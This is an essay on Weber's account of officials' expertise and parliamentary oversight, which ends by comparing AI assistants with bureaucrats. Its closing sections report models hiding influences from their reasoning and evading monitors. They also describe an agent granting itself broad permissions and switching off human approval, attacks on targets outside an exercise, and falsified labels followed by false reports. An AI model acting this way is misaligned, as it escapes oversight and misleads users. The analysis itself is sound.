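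Research that credits politicians with control has a similar problem. Baekgaard, Blom-Hansen and Serritzlew (2015), in *When Politics Matters*, note that three decades of studies had found that political ideology helps explain public policy, but that almost none had taken account of the permanent officials. Suppose left-wing towns spend more on schools and also tend to employ officials who favour spending. A researcher who records only which party governs each town will attribute all the extra spending to the politicians. Some of it may be due to the officials, although the politicians may have hired them for their views.

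### Choosing and replacing officials

Politicians who distrust their officials can often appoint others. Much research examines how they do this, but Bach observes that it deals only marginally with the content of policy. It is therefore better evidence of politicians' efforts to gain control than of what they do with it. A new government may also inherit officials who disagree with it, either because another party filled the ministry with its supporters or because people who share that party's outlook chose to work there.

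Appointing loyalists may also leave a politician with less expertise. In *When bureaucratic expertise comes under attack*, Johan Christensen (2022) expects a trade-off, because devoted supporters may lack the necessary knowledge and the best experts may not sympathise with the government. Crawford and Sobel's model helps to explain the choice. A minister who appoints a friend gets less biased advice, but the friend may know less.

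Christensen describes an "expertise bargain", in which officials offer politicians knowledge and skills in return for some responsibility and freedom of action. He argues that neither side simply dictates terms to the other. After an economic crisis or a change of government, politicians may decide that the officials' knowledge no longer serves their goals, and can then tighten their control or promote a different kind of expert. Officials can also try to change the bargain, for instance by bringing in new ideas from their academic profession or demanding more independence. The result depends on how the other side responds and how long each side keeps up the effort.

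He applied this idea to economic policy in New Zealand, Norway and Denmark from the 1930s to the 1950s and in the 1970s and 1980s. In both periods, economic, political and intellectual shocks discredited the existing expertise, and politicians and officials tried to change the bargain. The role and type of expertise changed significantly, but differently in each country.

This seriously qualifies Weber's view that the expert's advantage is a settled feature of a developed bureaucracy. Officials gain influence from what they know only as long as politicians consider it worth knowing. But a government that replaces its lawyers with economists still has to take expert advice. The politicians may have chosen economists because they expected to like their advice, and still be unable to judge it.

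### When officials get the upper hand

The most useful evidence on when officials prevail comes from comparisons between countries. Bach describes a 2013 study by Johan Christensen on tax policy in New Zealand and Ireland. New Zealand pioneered neoliberal tax reform, while Ireland kept to a more conventional policy. New Zealand's finance officials included many specialist economists, and anyone could compete to join the civil service. Ireland had a closed civil service with a tradition of generalists. The New Zealand economists had clear ideas about taxation and urged them on politicians. Irish officials were more passive and took much more guidance from politicians.

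Christensen argued that clear policy ideas give officials the upper hand because they let them set the agenda. Officials with the same training are more likely to share such ideas. This helps to explain how a whole department can come to give the same advice, which the formal models leave out. It also complicates Weber's picture of the powerful official as a lifelong administrator. Both countries had experienced officials with access to the files, but the more open civil service had more influence over tax policy. Shared technical knowledge seems to have mattered more here than official information.

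The two countries differ in many ways besides their civil services, and New Zealand's politicians may have been readier for reform. But Lucia Quaglia's study of Italy supports the same conclusion. She found that economists in the central bank and the economics ministry, many with foreign training, successfully promoted neoliberal policies. They had a near monopoly of technical knowledge, and the central bank was highly independent of politicians. Quaglia considered and rejected other explanations for the change in policy, which makes her case stronger than most. Both studies concern economic policy, though, and officials in a field without such a dominant profession may find it harder to agree among themselves.

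Weber's prediction is therefore most likely to hold when officials agree on a definite policy, politicians have only a vague idea of what they want, and nobody outside the administration can offer a competing expert opinion. It is less reliable when politicians have firm views, since they may resist unwelcome evidence and officials will try to anticipate their objections. Even then, a politician controls only the matters he can recognise as important. A minister who opposes higher taxes will notice a proposal to raise income tax, but he may miss a change in how firms calculate their taxable profits.

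## The checks Weber proposed and how they have worked

The checks Weber discussed let political masters test what their officials tell them, though he did not expect masters ever to know as much as officials do. Each check counters a particular advantage that officials have. A council of experts, or a hearing where experts testify under oath, tests technical knowledge. Files, inspections and sworn witnesses provide official information. A right of inquiry forces officials to disclose what they would rather keep secret.

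### Councils of experts

Kings were the first to need such a check. In the excerpt in *Theoretical Genealogies*, Weber describes rulers who set up permanent councils, which he called collegiate bodies, when administration became too technical for them to manage by consulting a few trusted friends. The ruler chaired the council, at least in theory. The expert responsible for a matter submitted a formal paper, the other members gave reasoned opinions, and the ruler approved or rejected the council's decision.

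The ruler could use the experts' knowledge in this way while they kept one another in check. If the typhoid memorandum had gone to a council, a treasury official might have questioned the price of the sand filter, and an engineer might have asked why nobody had suggested a pipe. The tsar's ministries also contradicted one another, but through intrigue and separate memoranda, whereas council members had to answer each other's objections in front of the ruler.

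A council is less useful against the advantage officials get from official information. The engineer could ask about a pipe, but only the public health section had the letters from the neighbouring town. Weber did not claim that councils generally worked, and he thought no one could say how often rulers managed to form their specialists into a unit. But he credited councils with teaching administrators to be matter-of-fact.

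Permanent advisers could also become masters. Weber mentions earlier councils of elders, such as the Roman Senate, which began by advising rulers and often took over their power because the council outlasted individual rulers. He distinguishes these from councils of trained specialists, though a permanent council of specialists would seem to have the same opportunity to take power.

The councils' procedure was slow by design, because each paper needed replies with reasons. Weber thought councils disappeared when better communications and more technical work required quick, unambiguous decisions. Rulers also came to value unified leadership more than thorough preparation, especially once they faced parliaments and public criticism, probably because a government under attack does not want its experts' disagreements on record. Single ministers replaced the councils. By this account, the rise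 of parliaments helped remove one check on officials, and in Germany this happened before parliament had the power to provide another.

### Hearings, files and inspections

Parliament's equivalent of the council was the committee hearing under oath, which Weber considered the only guarantee that experts would be questioned thoroughly. In such a hearing, the ministry's bacteriologist would have to defend the word "contaminated" to a professor who could ask about the weather at the time.

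An oath discourages experts from lying, but they can still be wrong, and the deputies would still have to choose between honest experts who disagreed. *Max Weber, Parliamentarism and the Rhetorical Culture of Politics* (Palonen, 2004) connects Weber's support for parliament with his view that scholarly knowledge depends on competition between perspectives. On that reading, a hearing can be useful even if the deputies remain laymen, because it shows them where the experts disagree and why.

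Files, inspections and sworn witnesses make up for one another's weaknesses. Files are convenient, but they contain only what somebody wrote down. A deputy who visits a waterworks on a dry day can see that the river is clear, but he won't learn what the mayor of the next town said six years ago. The clerk who handled the letters may remember. Weber thought a committee needed the right to get such information at short notice, even for the simplest technical questions.

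Under these checks, the permanent under-secretary would still know more than his minister about technical matters, and Weber did not want to change that. A minister who learned as much about filtration as his specialists would have little time left to decide how much clean water was worth to the country. Weber wanted parliament to be able to find out when officials used their greater knowledge for their own goals. He expected the power of officials "in its proper place" to survive this kind of control.

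### A right of inquiry for the minority

The right of inquiry would give parliament these powers by law. Weber expected parliament to use it only occasionally, because the mere existence of what he called a "rod of chastisement" would make the heads of the administration explain themselves. An official tempted to leave something out of a memorandum would have to consider that a committee might one day read the file.

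A check that works as a threat is hard to evaluate. If parliament holds few inquiries, officials may be behaving well, or they may have learned that parliament never carries out the threat. Weber pointed to England, where he thought inquiries had made officials honest and educated the public about politics. He considered the attention that the English press and public gave to committee proceedings the best sign of a nation's political maturity. But English officials also worked for ministers who needed parliament's support, so inquiries cannot be the only reason for these results.

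Weber took seriously one objection from constitutional lawyers, that the Reichstag made its own rules of procedure, so the majority could refuse to hold an inquiry or design one that would avoid unwelcome conclusions. He proposed writing the right of inquiry into law and giving it to a minority of, "say, one hundred members", about a quarter of the Reichstag's 397. The minority would also have seats on the committee and the right to ask questions and submit its own report. He noted that other countries had no such guarantee, and that in England the minority had relied on the parties' courtesy to one another.

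The minority's right matters more under the parliamentary government that Weber wanted. When the leaders of the majority are also the ministers, their followers have little reason to expose failures in the ministries. Weber thought that most deputies everywhere obeyed their leaders blindly as long as the leaders were successful. The opposition has a reason to look for failures, but also a reason to exaggerate them.

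### A parliament that works

Deputies can make little use of these powers if they don't know what to ask. Weber therefore wanted a "working" parliament that continuously shared in government and in the control of the administration, rather than one that only made speeches. He claimed that every important English parliamentary leader had trained in committees and gained experience of a series of government departments. A deputy who had spent ten years on a public health committee could not test water himself, but he would probably know to ask when the ministry had taken its samples.

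Such work requires professional members of parliament, with their own offices, staff and sources of information. Weber thought the heads of the administration instinctively disliked these members, because they supervised officials' work and might compete with officials for the leading posts. He believed this rivalry explained the effort to keep parliament ignorant.

Weber wanted peacetime committees to develop from the Reichstag's wartime Main Committee, with representatives of the departments attending. But he warned that they would achieve little if the Reichstag could still only obstruct. The parties would use their seats to win small favours for their protégés, and the committees would waste the administration's time. Officials might welcome this, because distributing favours would make their position more secure. Committees would produce capable politicians only if success in them could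 lead to real power. This condition makes Weber's proposal difficult to refute, since he could always blame a committee's failure on the constitution.

### From the empire to the Basic Law

The German Empire held many official inquiries, but the executive ordered most of them, and parliament could not investigate the government as Weber wanted. *Commissions of Inquiry in Germany* (1936) distinguishes parliamentary inquiries, which help a legislature control the executive, from those the executive orders. The Bundesrat ordered inquiries of the second kind in the 1870s, when it had employers investigated over the factory work of women and children and the conditions of apprentices.

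That changed after the revolution of 1918. In December, Weber took part in the interior ministry's discussions to prepare the Weimar constitution. Historians usually credit him with the minority's right of inquiry in Article 34. The article obliged the Reichstag to set up a committee of inquiry if a fifth of its members demanded one. The committee had to take evidence in public unless two thirds of its members voted for secrecy, and the authorities had to hand over their files on request.

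In November 1919 Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg took over a hearing of one of the first committees, which was investigating the causes of the German defeat. He ignored the chairman's questions and read out a prepared statement claiming that the army had been stabbed in the back. The hearing gave this false explanation a far larger audience than it would otherwise have had. Parliament had gained the power to summon the country's most famous officer before it had learned how to question him. Wegener found that later committees often became as secretive as the administration.

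The Basic Law, adopted in 1949 as West Germany's constitution and now in force across Germany, kept the right of inquiry in Article 44. It raised the threshold to a quarter of the members, close to Weber's original figure. An opposition with fewer seats than that cannot force an inquiry on its own. After the 2013 election, the two largest political groups governed together, and the opposition had 127 of 631 seats, about a fifth. The majority agreed to change the rules of procedure for that parliament so that 120 members could demand an inquiry. This restored the opposition's right, but made it depend on the majority's goodwill, which Weber had wanted to avoid.

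### When the government refuses to answer

Inquiries take a lot of work, so members of parliament more often get information by asking the government questions. Ministers can give empty answers, as Weber complained, but in Germany they now risk a lawsuit. Taylor (2019), in *Ways of Making You Talk*, examines a series of Federal Constitutional Court rulings on whether the government had properly answered members of the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

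The court derived the duty to answer from two very general articles of the Basic Law, which say that members represent the whole people and that all state authority comes from the people. The Bundestag is the only federal body that the people elect directly, and the court reasoned that it could not oversee the government without sharing in the government's knowledge. The government may refuse to answer if:

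- it is not responsible for the matter;
- the question intrudes on the core of executive decision-making;
- an answer would violate the basic rights of third parties; or
- an answer would endanger the welfare of the state.

The government has to prove that an exception applies and give detailed reasons.

In one case, members of the Greens asked about a proposed sale of Leopard tanks to Saudi Arabia, and the government refused to answer. In 2014 the court decided that the cabinet committee responsible for arms exports could keep its deliberations secret but had to tell the Bundestag whether it had approved the sale. Taylor reports that the government then extended its rules on reporting arms exports and now normally discloses the type and number of weapons, the country, the firm and the value of the deal.

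The court also requires any danger the government cites to be real. In 2017 it considered questions about whether the intelligence services had agents among neo-Nazis at the time of the 1980 bombing of the Munich Oktoberfest. The government objected that answers could endanger its agents. The court accepted that this would often be a good reason, but thought such a danger unlikely after so many decades. It still allowed the government to withhold the number of agents in state police offices, because such details might identify individuals.

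These rulings have serious limits. The members who asked about the tanks waited more than three years for a decision. In late 2010 the Greens asked about the railways and the rescue of failing banks, and the court ruled in 2017. After such delays, the answer may no longer matter. The court also cannot order the government to comply; it can only declare what the law requires. Taylor nevertheless considers the system a considerable success.

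The court does not check whether the answers are true, either. When a member complained that the government had given a false answer, the court dismissed the case and suggested that he ask further questions. A ministry that wants to mislead parliament therefore does better to give a false answer than to refuse one. To discover that an answer is false, members need the files and witnesses that Weber thought they should have.

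Some parliaments have to enforce their own rights. Those in the British tradition often have strong powers on paper, including imprisonment, but a government with a majority can prevent its own chamber from using them. Upper houses are freer to act. In 2016 the upper house of the Australian state of Victoria suspended a minister for six months for refusing to provide documents. The government retaliated by blocking the joint sitting needed to fill a vacant opposition seat. New South Wales has had more success with an independent arbiter, usually a retired judge, who decides which documents the government must produce. Taylor notes that this is much faster than going to court, though an arbiter lacks a court's prestige.

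### Comparing 22 parliaments

A parliament needs more than a right to information. *Instrumente parlamentarischer Kontrolle der Exekutive in westlichen Demokratien* (Harfst and Schnapp, 2003) compares the tools that the parliaments of 22 Western democracies had for controlling the executive, mostly between 1970 and 1999. It ranks each parliament on its committee system, its staff and libraries, and its rights and sources of information, and then averages the rankings. Of the 21 countries with enough data for a ranking, the United States came first, Germany second, Japan third and France last.

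| | United States | Germany | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committees' information rights (0 to 6) | 6.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Staff per committee | 51 | 5 | 0.3 | 20 |
| Months the executive has to prepare the budget | 7 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Months parliament has to examine it | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Overall rank | 1 | 2 | 10 | 21 |

These figures from Harfst and Schnapp show that a parliament can be strong in some resources and weak in others. French committees had more staff than any others outside the United States, but their rights were weak, and the constitution allowed only six committees, which averaged 97 members. Britain, Weber's model of a working parliament, gave its committees good rights but almost no staff. It had no comprehensive system of permanent committees to oversee the government until 1979. These committees do not work on legislation, so their members don't learn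 about a subject by writing its laws. A large parliamentary library made up for some of this.

Across all the countries, parliaments with better committee systems tended to have stronger information rights, but neither was associated with having more staff. A parliament may therefore gain access to the files but have too few staff to read them.

Harfst and Schnapp had expected strong governments to keep their parliaments weak. But they found no systematic connection between the rankings and how long each country had been governed by a single-party majority or by a coalition no larger than it needed to be. This is encouraging for Weber's proposals, since it suggests that even a parliament facing a strong government can equip itself. With so few countries, however, they could easily have missed a modest effect.

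The ranking has some limitations. It counts the total numbers of members and staff, which favours large countries, and gives equal weight to three very different things. The data are more than 25 years old. Above all, as Harfst and Schnapp acknowledge, the study measured what tools parliaments had, not how well they used them, so it could credit a committee with the power to summon any minister even if the committee never used it.

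### Laws that let anyone ask

Weber wanted parliament to obtain information and pass it on to the public, whereas freedom-of-information laws let people request government documents directly. Sweden introduced the first in 1766, the United States followed in 1966, and a federal law took effect in Germany in 2006. Under such a law, the newspaper in the typhoid case could apply for the letters from the neighbouring town. If the ministry refused, it would have to cite an exception in the law, and the newspaper could appeal.

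Harfst and Schnapp borrow a distinction between two kinds of oversight. "Police patrols" are regular checks, such as committee work. "Fire alarms" go off only when somebody notices a problem and reports it, for instance to an ombudsman. Information laws let more people raise the alarm. These laws take little work from parliament, but they depend on somebody knowing what to request, so they would not have helped anyone who did not know that the neighbouring town had been asked for water.

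Some of the best evidence that these laws can change officials' behaviour comes from a field experiment in Delhi, reported in Leonid Peisakhin and Paul Pinto's *Is Transparency an Effective Anti-Corruption Strategy?* (2010). It studied slum dwellers applying for ration cards. Some paid a bribe, some filed an information request about the state of their application, some had a letter of support from a local organisation, and the rest simply applied. The information request worked almost as well as the bribe, while most people in the last two groups were still waiting long afterwards. The officials processed the applications because somebody could now see that they were delaying. But each applicant knew which file to ask about, which is rarely true of someone investigating a policy.

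In *Sunshine as Disinfectant* (2014), Adriana Cordis and Patrick Warren examined American states that replaced a weak freedom of information law with a strong one. Corruption convictions of state and local officials roughly doubled after the change and then gradually declined. Cordis and Warren inferred that the new laws first exposed more corruption and then deterred it, reducing corrupt acts by about a fifth. The inference is reasonable, though convictions might also have declined because prosecutors lost interest.

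*The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (Hazell, Worthy and Glover, 2010) concluded that the Act had made the government more open and accountable, but had not improved public understanding of how the government made decisions or increased trust in it. This counts against Weber's hope that officials would earn more appreciation if the public could see their work. Journalists have more reason to request documents about a failure than about a competent decision, so the documents that reach the public may give a worse impression than the files as a whole would.

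### Does parliament only acquire new experts to depend on?

A deputy who doesn't know enough to judge the ministry's bacteriologist also can't judge one employed by parliament. Weber's professional politician, with his office and staff, may therefore come to depend on his own experts instead of the ministry's. The American Congress has the largest staff of any legislature. In *Unelected Representatives* (1980), the political scientist Michael Malbin argued that congressional staff had come to start projects and negotiate on the members' behalf, and that they added to the members' workload instead of reducing it.

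Parliament's experts may come from the administration it is supposed to control. Some Bundestag committee staff are officials on loan from the ministries, and in Greece each member of parliament had three assistants from the state administration. Harfst and Schnapp could not tell whether such people strengthen parliament's control or undermine it. Officials on loan know the ministry well, which is useful, but they may hesitate to embarrass their future superiors if they expect to return there.

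The Bundestag's inquiry into foreign intelligence services shows the danger more clearly. The committee wanted to examine the "selectors", the search terms that the American National Security Agency had used for internet surveillance, but the government did not want to show them without American consent. The committee and the cabinet appointed a retired judge, Kurt Graulich, to read the list and report on it, over the opposition's objections. The government argued that the secret remained within the government because it had appointed him.

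Two opposition parties sued to see the list, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled against them because it feared that disclosure would damage cooperation with foreign intelligence services. Taylor notes that critics accused the court of inventing a new exception to parliament's rights. Graulich may have done his work perfectly, but the opposition had no way to check it. Instead of relying on the government's account of the list, it now had to rely on the account of a man the government had helped to choose.

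The risk raised by the objection is real, but the two kinds of dependence differ in several ways. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser's knowledge is harmless if he shares the master's aims. A committee can choose staff who share its aims and dismiss those who don't, but it has to take the ministry's officials as they are. Parliament's bacteriologist is also easier to replace than the official who holds the files.

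A second expert also helps a deputy who can't judge either expert. If the two disagree, he knows the ministry's answer is less certain than it sounded, and he can ask each to explain the difference. Government and opposition members usually want different answers, so each side has a reason to look for weaknesses in the expert the other prefers. The council of experts did the same for the king, but a parliament can do it in public.

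How much protection this gives depends on where the experts come from. If officials were as like-minded as New Zealand's economists, and parliament hired its own economists from the same few universities, its experts might give it the same advice as the officials.

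## How far an AI assistant resembles Weber's official

A minister who distrusts his officials can now get a second opinion from an AI assistant instead of hiring an expert. These assistants are built on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text, and they can answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks. Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, used the assistant ChatGPT. In March 2025 *New Scientist* published some of his questions, which it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. He had asked why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what terms such as "quantum" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said that ChatGPT did not replace the advice he routinely received from officials.

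Kyle was mostly asking for technical knowledge. A public chatbot has no access to a department's files, so it can't tell a minister what his officials left out of a memorandum. It can help him prepare to question them, as an engineer might have helped a friend who was a deputy in Weber's day. Anyone with a phone can consult it. The records don't show whether any of the answers influenced policy.

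Two months earlier, the same government had announced Humphrey, a set of AI tools for civil servants. It is named after Sir Humphrey Appleby, the senior official in the BBC comedy *Yes Minister*, who manages his minister largely by deciding what the minister hears. One of the tools sorts and summarises the public's responses to government consultations. It handles official information and does the same job as the section head in the typhoid case, who cut eight pages to one. An official who reads only the summary depends on the tool much as his minister depends on him.

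### Knowing the subject

An official usually knows one subject well, while an assistant can advise the same person on a lease, a rash and a spreadsheet. Most people are dilettantes in at least two of these, and a person who can't follow an expert's argument is tempted to accept the conclusion. This happens to powerful people too. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) quotes the American judge John Paul Stevens on a highly technical dispute about pollution rules: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency."

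Weber's minister had some idea where an expert's competence ended, because he knew that a bacteriologist had not studied law. The limits of an AI assistant's competence are less obvious. It may solve a difficult problem and fail at one that looks easier, writing with the same confidence both times, and users who need the answer because they don't know the subject will struggle to tell whether it is right.

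Using an assistant may also make people less expert. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on software developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and correcting code, and were not significantly faster on average. Because the developers were learning something new, the experiments don't show that experienced programmers forget what they know. But a programmer who never learns the tools his assistant uses may become a layman in his own profession, much as Weber's minister was a layman when he arrived at the ministry.

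### Reading the files

In an ordinary conversation with an assistant, the user has the official information. He knows his symptoms or has the lease in front of him, and the assistant has only what he tells it about them. This is reversed when he gives it a long task. Suppose he asks it to find out why a billing program charges some customers twice. The assistant reads two hundred files, tries four repairs and reports in one paragraph that it has solved the problem. It now has the official information about the case, and he has only its summary.

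Software companies have gone furthest in working this way. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output by the number of software changes each engineer completed. Colleagues normally review changes before the company adopts them. By the end of the study, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written. The number of changes had tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

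The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a human reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Reviewers continued to approve about half of all changes without comment. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of changes.

The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, so perhaps much of the earlier reviewing had been unnecessary. But He and colleagues warn that the reversal rate is a crude measure, which misses many defects and is a poor guide to whether anyone will be able to maintain the code. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read it carefully. The findings come from a single company that was unusually enthusiastic about AI and placed no limit on its use.

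Unlike the Reichstag, these reviewers could open every file, so a right of inquiry would have given them no more access. They lacked time, like the minister with ten minutes for the typhoid case. Using AI to help with the reading may not solve this. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said AI improved the quality and speed of reviews, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume.

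Some people who build AI systems describe the same experience. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code anymore. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and he realises that he no longer knows what he has been doing. These accounts don't show how common the experience is, but they illustrate Bodkin and colleagues' argument that AI may produce too much output for humans to oversee long before that output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, users will lack official information before they lack technical knowledge.

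### Instructions the user cannot see

Weber's officials kept secrets about the business they handled. With an AI assistant, the instructions it works under may also be secret. A company that builds a product on a language model usually writes instructions that the assistant receives before the user types anything, and the user normally can't read them. Most are harmless. A bank, for example, may tell its assistant to be brief and discuss only banking, and it has an ordinary commercial reason to keep the wording from competitors.

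In February 2025, users of Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI, discovered that it had been given an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. A user who checked Grok's answers for errors might never have noticed, because an answer can omit those sources and still contain no errors.

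A user who can't read the assistant's instructions doesn't know whether it is biased or in which direction, so he can't correct for the bias the way Crawford and Sobel's minister can with his official. The instructions are a shallow secret, since anyone can find out that such instructions exist and ask to see them, but few people have a reason to ask until an answer looks odd.

### Reasoning that omits the real reason

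Many recent models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. The developer can have people or a second model check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. That works only if the reasoning reflects what produced the answer.

Researchers test this by giving a model a multiple-choice question, then repeating the question with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor thinks it is correct. If the model switches to that option, the researchers conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reported that the reasoning acknowledged some kinds of hint in as few as 25 per cent of cases.

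*Lie to Me* (2026) compares models' reasoning with the answers users see. In the most extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93 per cent of its reasoning passages and in none of its answers. Two other models acknowledged it in about 98 per cent of passages but only 3 and 5 per cent of answers. Someone who reads only the answers is like the minister who read that the water was contaminated and never heard about the storm. The measurements are rough, since the reasoning of the models in this study counted as faithful 70 per cent of the time by one method and 83 per cent by another.

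OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, on 3 September 2026 and acknowledged that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. In tests described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a second model read Astra's reasoning and tried to work out what had influenced Astra or what Astra had done. It succeeded less often than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes almost empty. Most of the difference disappeared when Astra wrote more.

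A smaller difference remained in one group of health questions, where testers added something that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's, the reverse of the pattern in *Lie to Me*. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless calls Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers and users intend. An official may likewise become more loyal while writing fewer minutes, though his superiors then have less evidence of his loyalty.

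Secrecy requires intent, and none of these results proves that a model intended to withhold anything. A model may have no access to what influenced its answer, just as people often misjudge their own reasons. A model that has learned to answer briefly may leave out the hint for the same reason the section head left out the storm. OpenAI thought the vaguer language in some of Astra's reasoning about coding tasks was not necessarily deliberate.

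### Losing control to an adviser who doesn't want it

Weber described two problems that people often confuse when they discuss AI. In the first, which can be called the dilettante problem, a master loses control to an adviser who has no wish to take it, as the minister did with the loyal railway official. The reviewers He and colleagues studied risked this whenever they approved a change they had not read, whatever aims, if any, the software had. The second, secrecy in pursuit of power, also requires somebody with an interest in keeping things from the master.

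In Weber's case, that interest belonged to the official or his office. With an assistant, it could belong to the system, if training has given it aims of its own, or to the developer, who may want to sell subscriptions, avoid embarrassment or promote a political view. The instruction about Musk and Trump would have served someone's interest even if Grok had no interests of its own.

Making sure that nobody involved has a bad motive isn't enough, because an unbiased assistant can still misunderstand a request or get a fact wrong, and a user who can't evaluate the answer won't catch the mistake. In Crawford and Sobel's model an unbiased adviser does the master no harm, but that adviser knows both the truth and what the master wants. An assistant also has to make choices that the user never sees. If he asks for the best pension plan, the answer will include a judgement about how much risk he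 should take, just as the word "contaminated" did in the typhoid case.

A single bad answer rarely shows which problem produced it. Suppose an assistant recommends a program made by its own developer. It may be following a hidden instruction, it may have learned from text full of praise for the program, or the program may be the best one available. The user sees the same recommendation in all three cases. Even a developer who truthfully denies giving such an instruction can't rule out the influence of the training text without testing for it.

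### Do AI agents try to gather power?

Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents (assistants that carry out long tasks with little supervision) have no interest in power. Shariff, an independent researcher who writes mainly for companies, borrows Weber's distinction between the formal right to command and the likelihood of being obeyed. People in organisations persistently create a gap between the two, but an agent has "no analogous tendency", because it pursues whatever objective it is given. Shariff concludes that this makes it a perfect instrument for whoever controls its objective, permissions and the data it relies on.

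Shariff's argument deliberately leaves aside Weber's theory of bureaucracy, so it is not a direct reply to his claims about officials. It is persuasive about the people who design agents. One employee's addition to Grok's instructions could affect the answers every user received, which is more influence than most officials have. But Shariff gives no evidence that agents are perfect instruments, and developers' own reports suggest they are not.

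OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its employees' past work and simulated how Astra would have continued them. Its monitoring system flagged 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. In one case, a user had asked for an automatic helper to check for failing tests every hour and repair them. Astra gave the helper every permission available in the connected chat, source-code and task systems, and switched off the requirement for a person to approve each action. If an official had done this for his own section, Weber would have seen it as an attempt to extend the section's powers.

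OpenAI attributes such behaviour mostly to overeagerness and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. It found no sign in these tasks that Astra was pursuing a larger plan. This explanation fits an experiment in which the British government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment. Astra acted maliciously against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

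An agent can acquire access it should not have simply because access helps it finish a job. Similarly, Bach found that officials who defend their section's territory seldom do so out of personal greed.

Deception is harder to explain as eagerness. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests AI systems, gave Astra a simulated research task that involved labelling data. Sol had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000, and in none of 20,000 when the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would cause. After some of the falsifications, Astra repeated the false claims to a person who asked about them, or failed to correct them. An official who did this would probably be protecting himself, but a system that had only learned to report success might behave the same way.

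Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way, because Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 41 and 51 per cent of samples at its two highest reasoning settings. Later models may also not continue the improvement. At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found it more deceptive than its predecessor, and that in some of them it had not accurately disclosed what it had done.

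These reports don't establish that any AI system wants power for its own sake, and Shariff may be right on that narrow point. But they are evidence against the idea that an AI system is a perfect instrument. The people who gave Astra its labelling task had not asked for false labels, and a false report misleads the user whether or not the system had anything to gain.

### A developer as second master

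An official normally serves one government at a time, but an assistant has to follow instructions from its user, the company whose product it is part of, and the developer that trained it. Developers have published rules about whose wishes prevail. OpenAI's rules, called the Model Spec, put OpenAI's own requirements first, then the instructions of the company that builds the product, and then the user's. The February 2025 version forbids the assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda, including through selective emphasis or by hiding relevant facts. The assistant may keep a company's instructions confidential but should not lie to protect them.

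Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, at one point compares Claude with a civil servant, a judge and a mediator. People in these roles serve others who disagree deeply about politics, so they have to be fair and keep most of their own opinions to themselves. Weber would have approved of this, but he would have found it strange that Anthropic permits Claude to refuse an order as a conscientious objector, because his official objects to a bad order and then carries it out as if he believed in it. Even when Claude refuses, it may not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for overseeing it.

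Weber thought an administration would fall apart without obedience, but an obedient one will also serve an enemy occupier. Anthropic's constitution addresses that danger by asking Claude to refuse to help people seize power illegitimately, as a soldier or an official might refuse. It notes that such people have always needed the cooperation of many others.

Such documents are evidence of what developers want, not of what their systems do. OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met the company's standards. The developer, which is one of the assistant's masters, also writes the rules. If its interests conflict with a user's, its own rules say how the conflict should be settled, and the user may not know that the conflict exists.

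*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) describes a further difficulty for governments that use AI. A system may favour the interests of the company that provides it. The company may also go bankrupt, lose interest in the product or use the government's dependence on it to blackmail the government. A company that runs a ministry's assistant on its own computers resembles the feudal knight, who owned his weapons, more than it resembles Weber's official.

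### Where the comparison breaks down

An assistant has no salary, pension or rank, and belongs to no social class. The canal rebels could defy the emperor because of the class they came from, and an assistant has nothing comparable. But it also has no career for a superior to threaten. Schmitz and Bryson argue that bureaucracies keep their members in line because people value promotion and fear punishment. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model that has behaved badly, which may stop it happening again but penalises nobody. Schmitz and Bryson conclude that identifiable people must remain accountable for what the system does.

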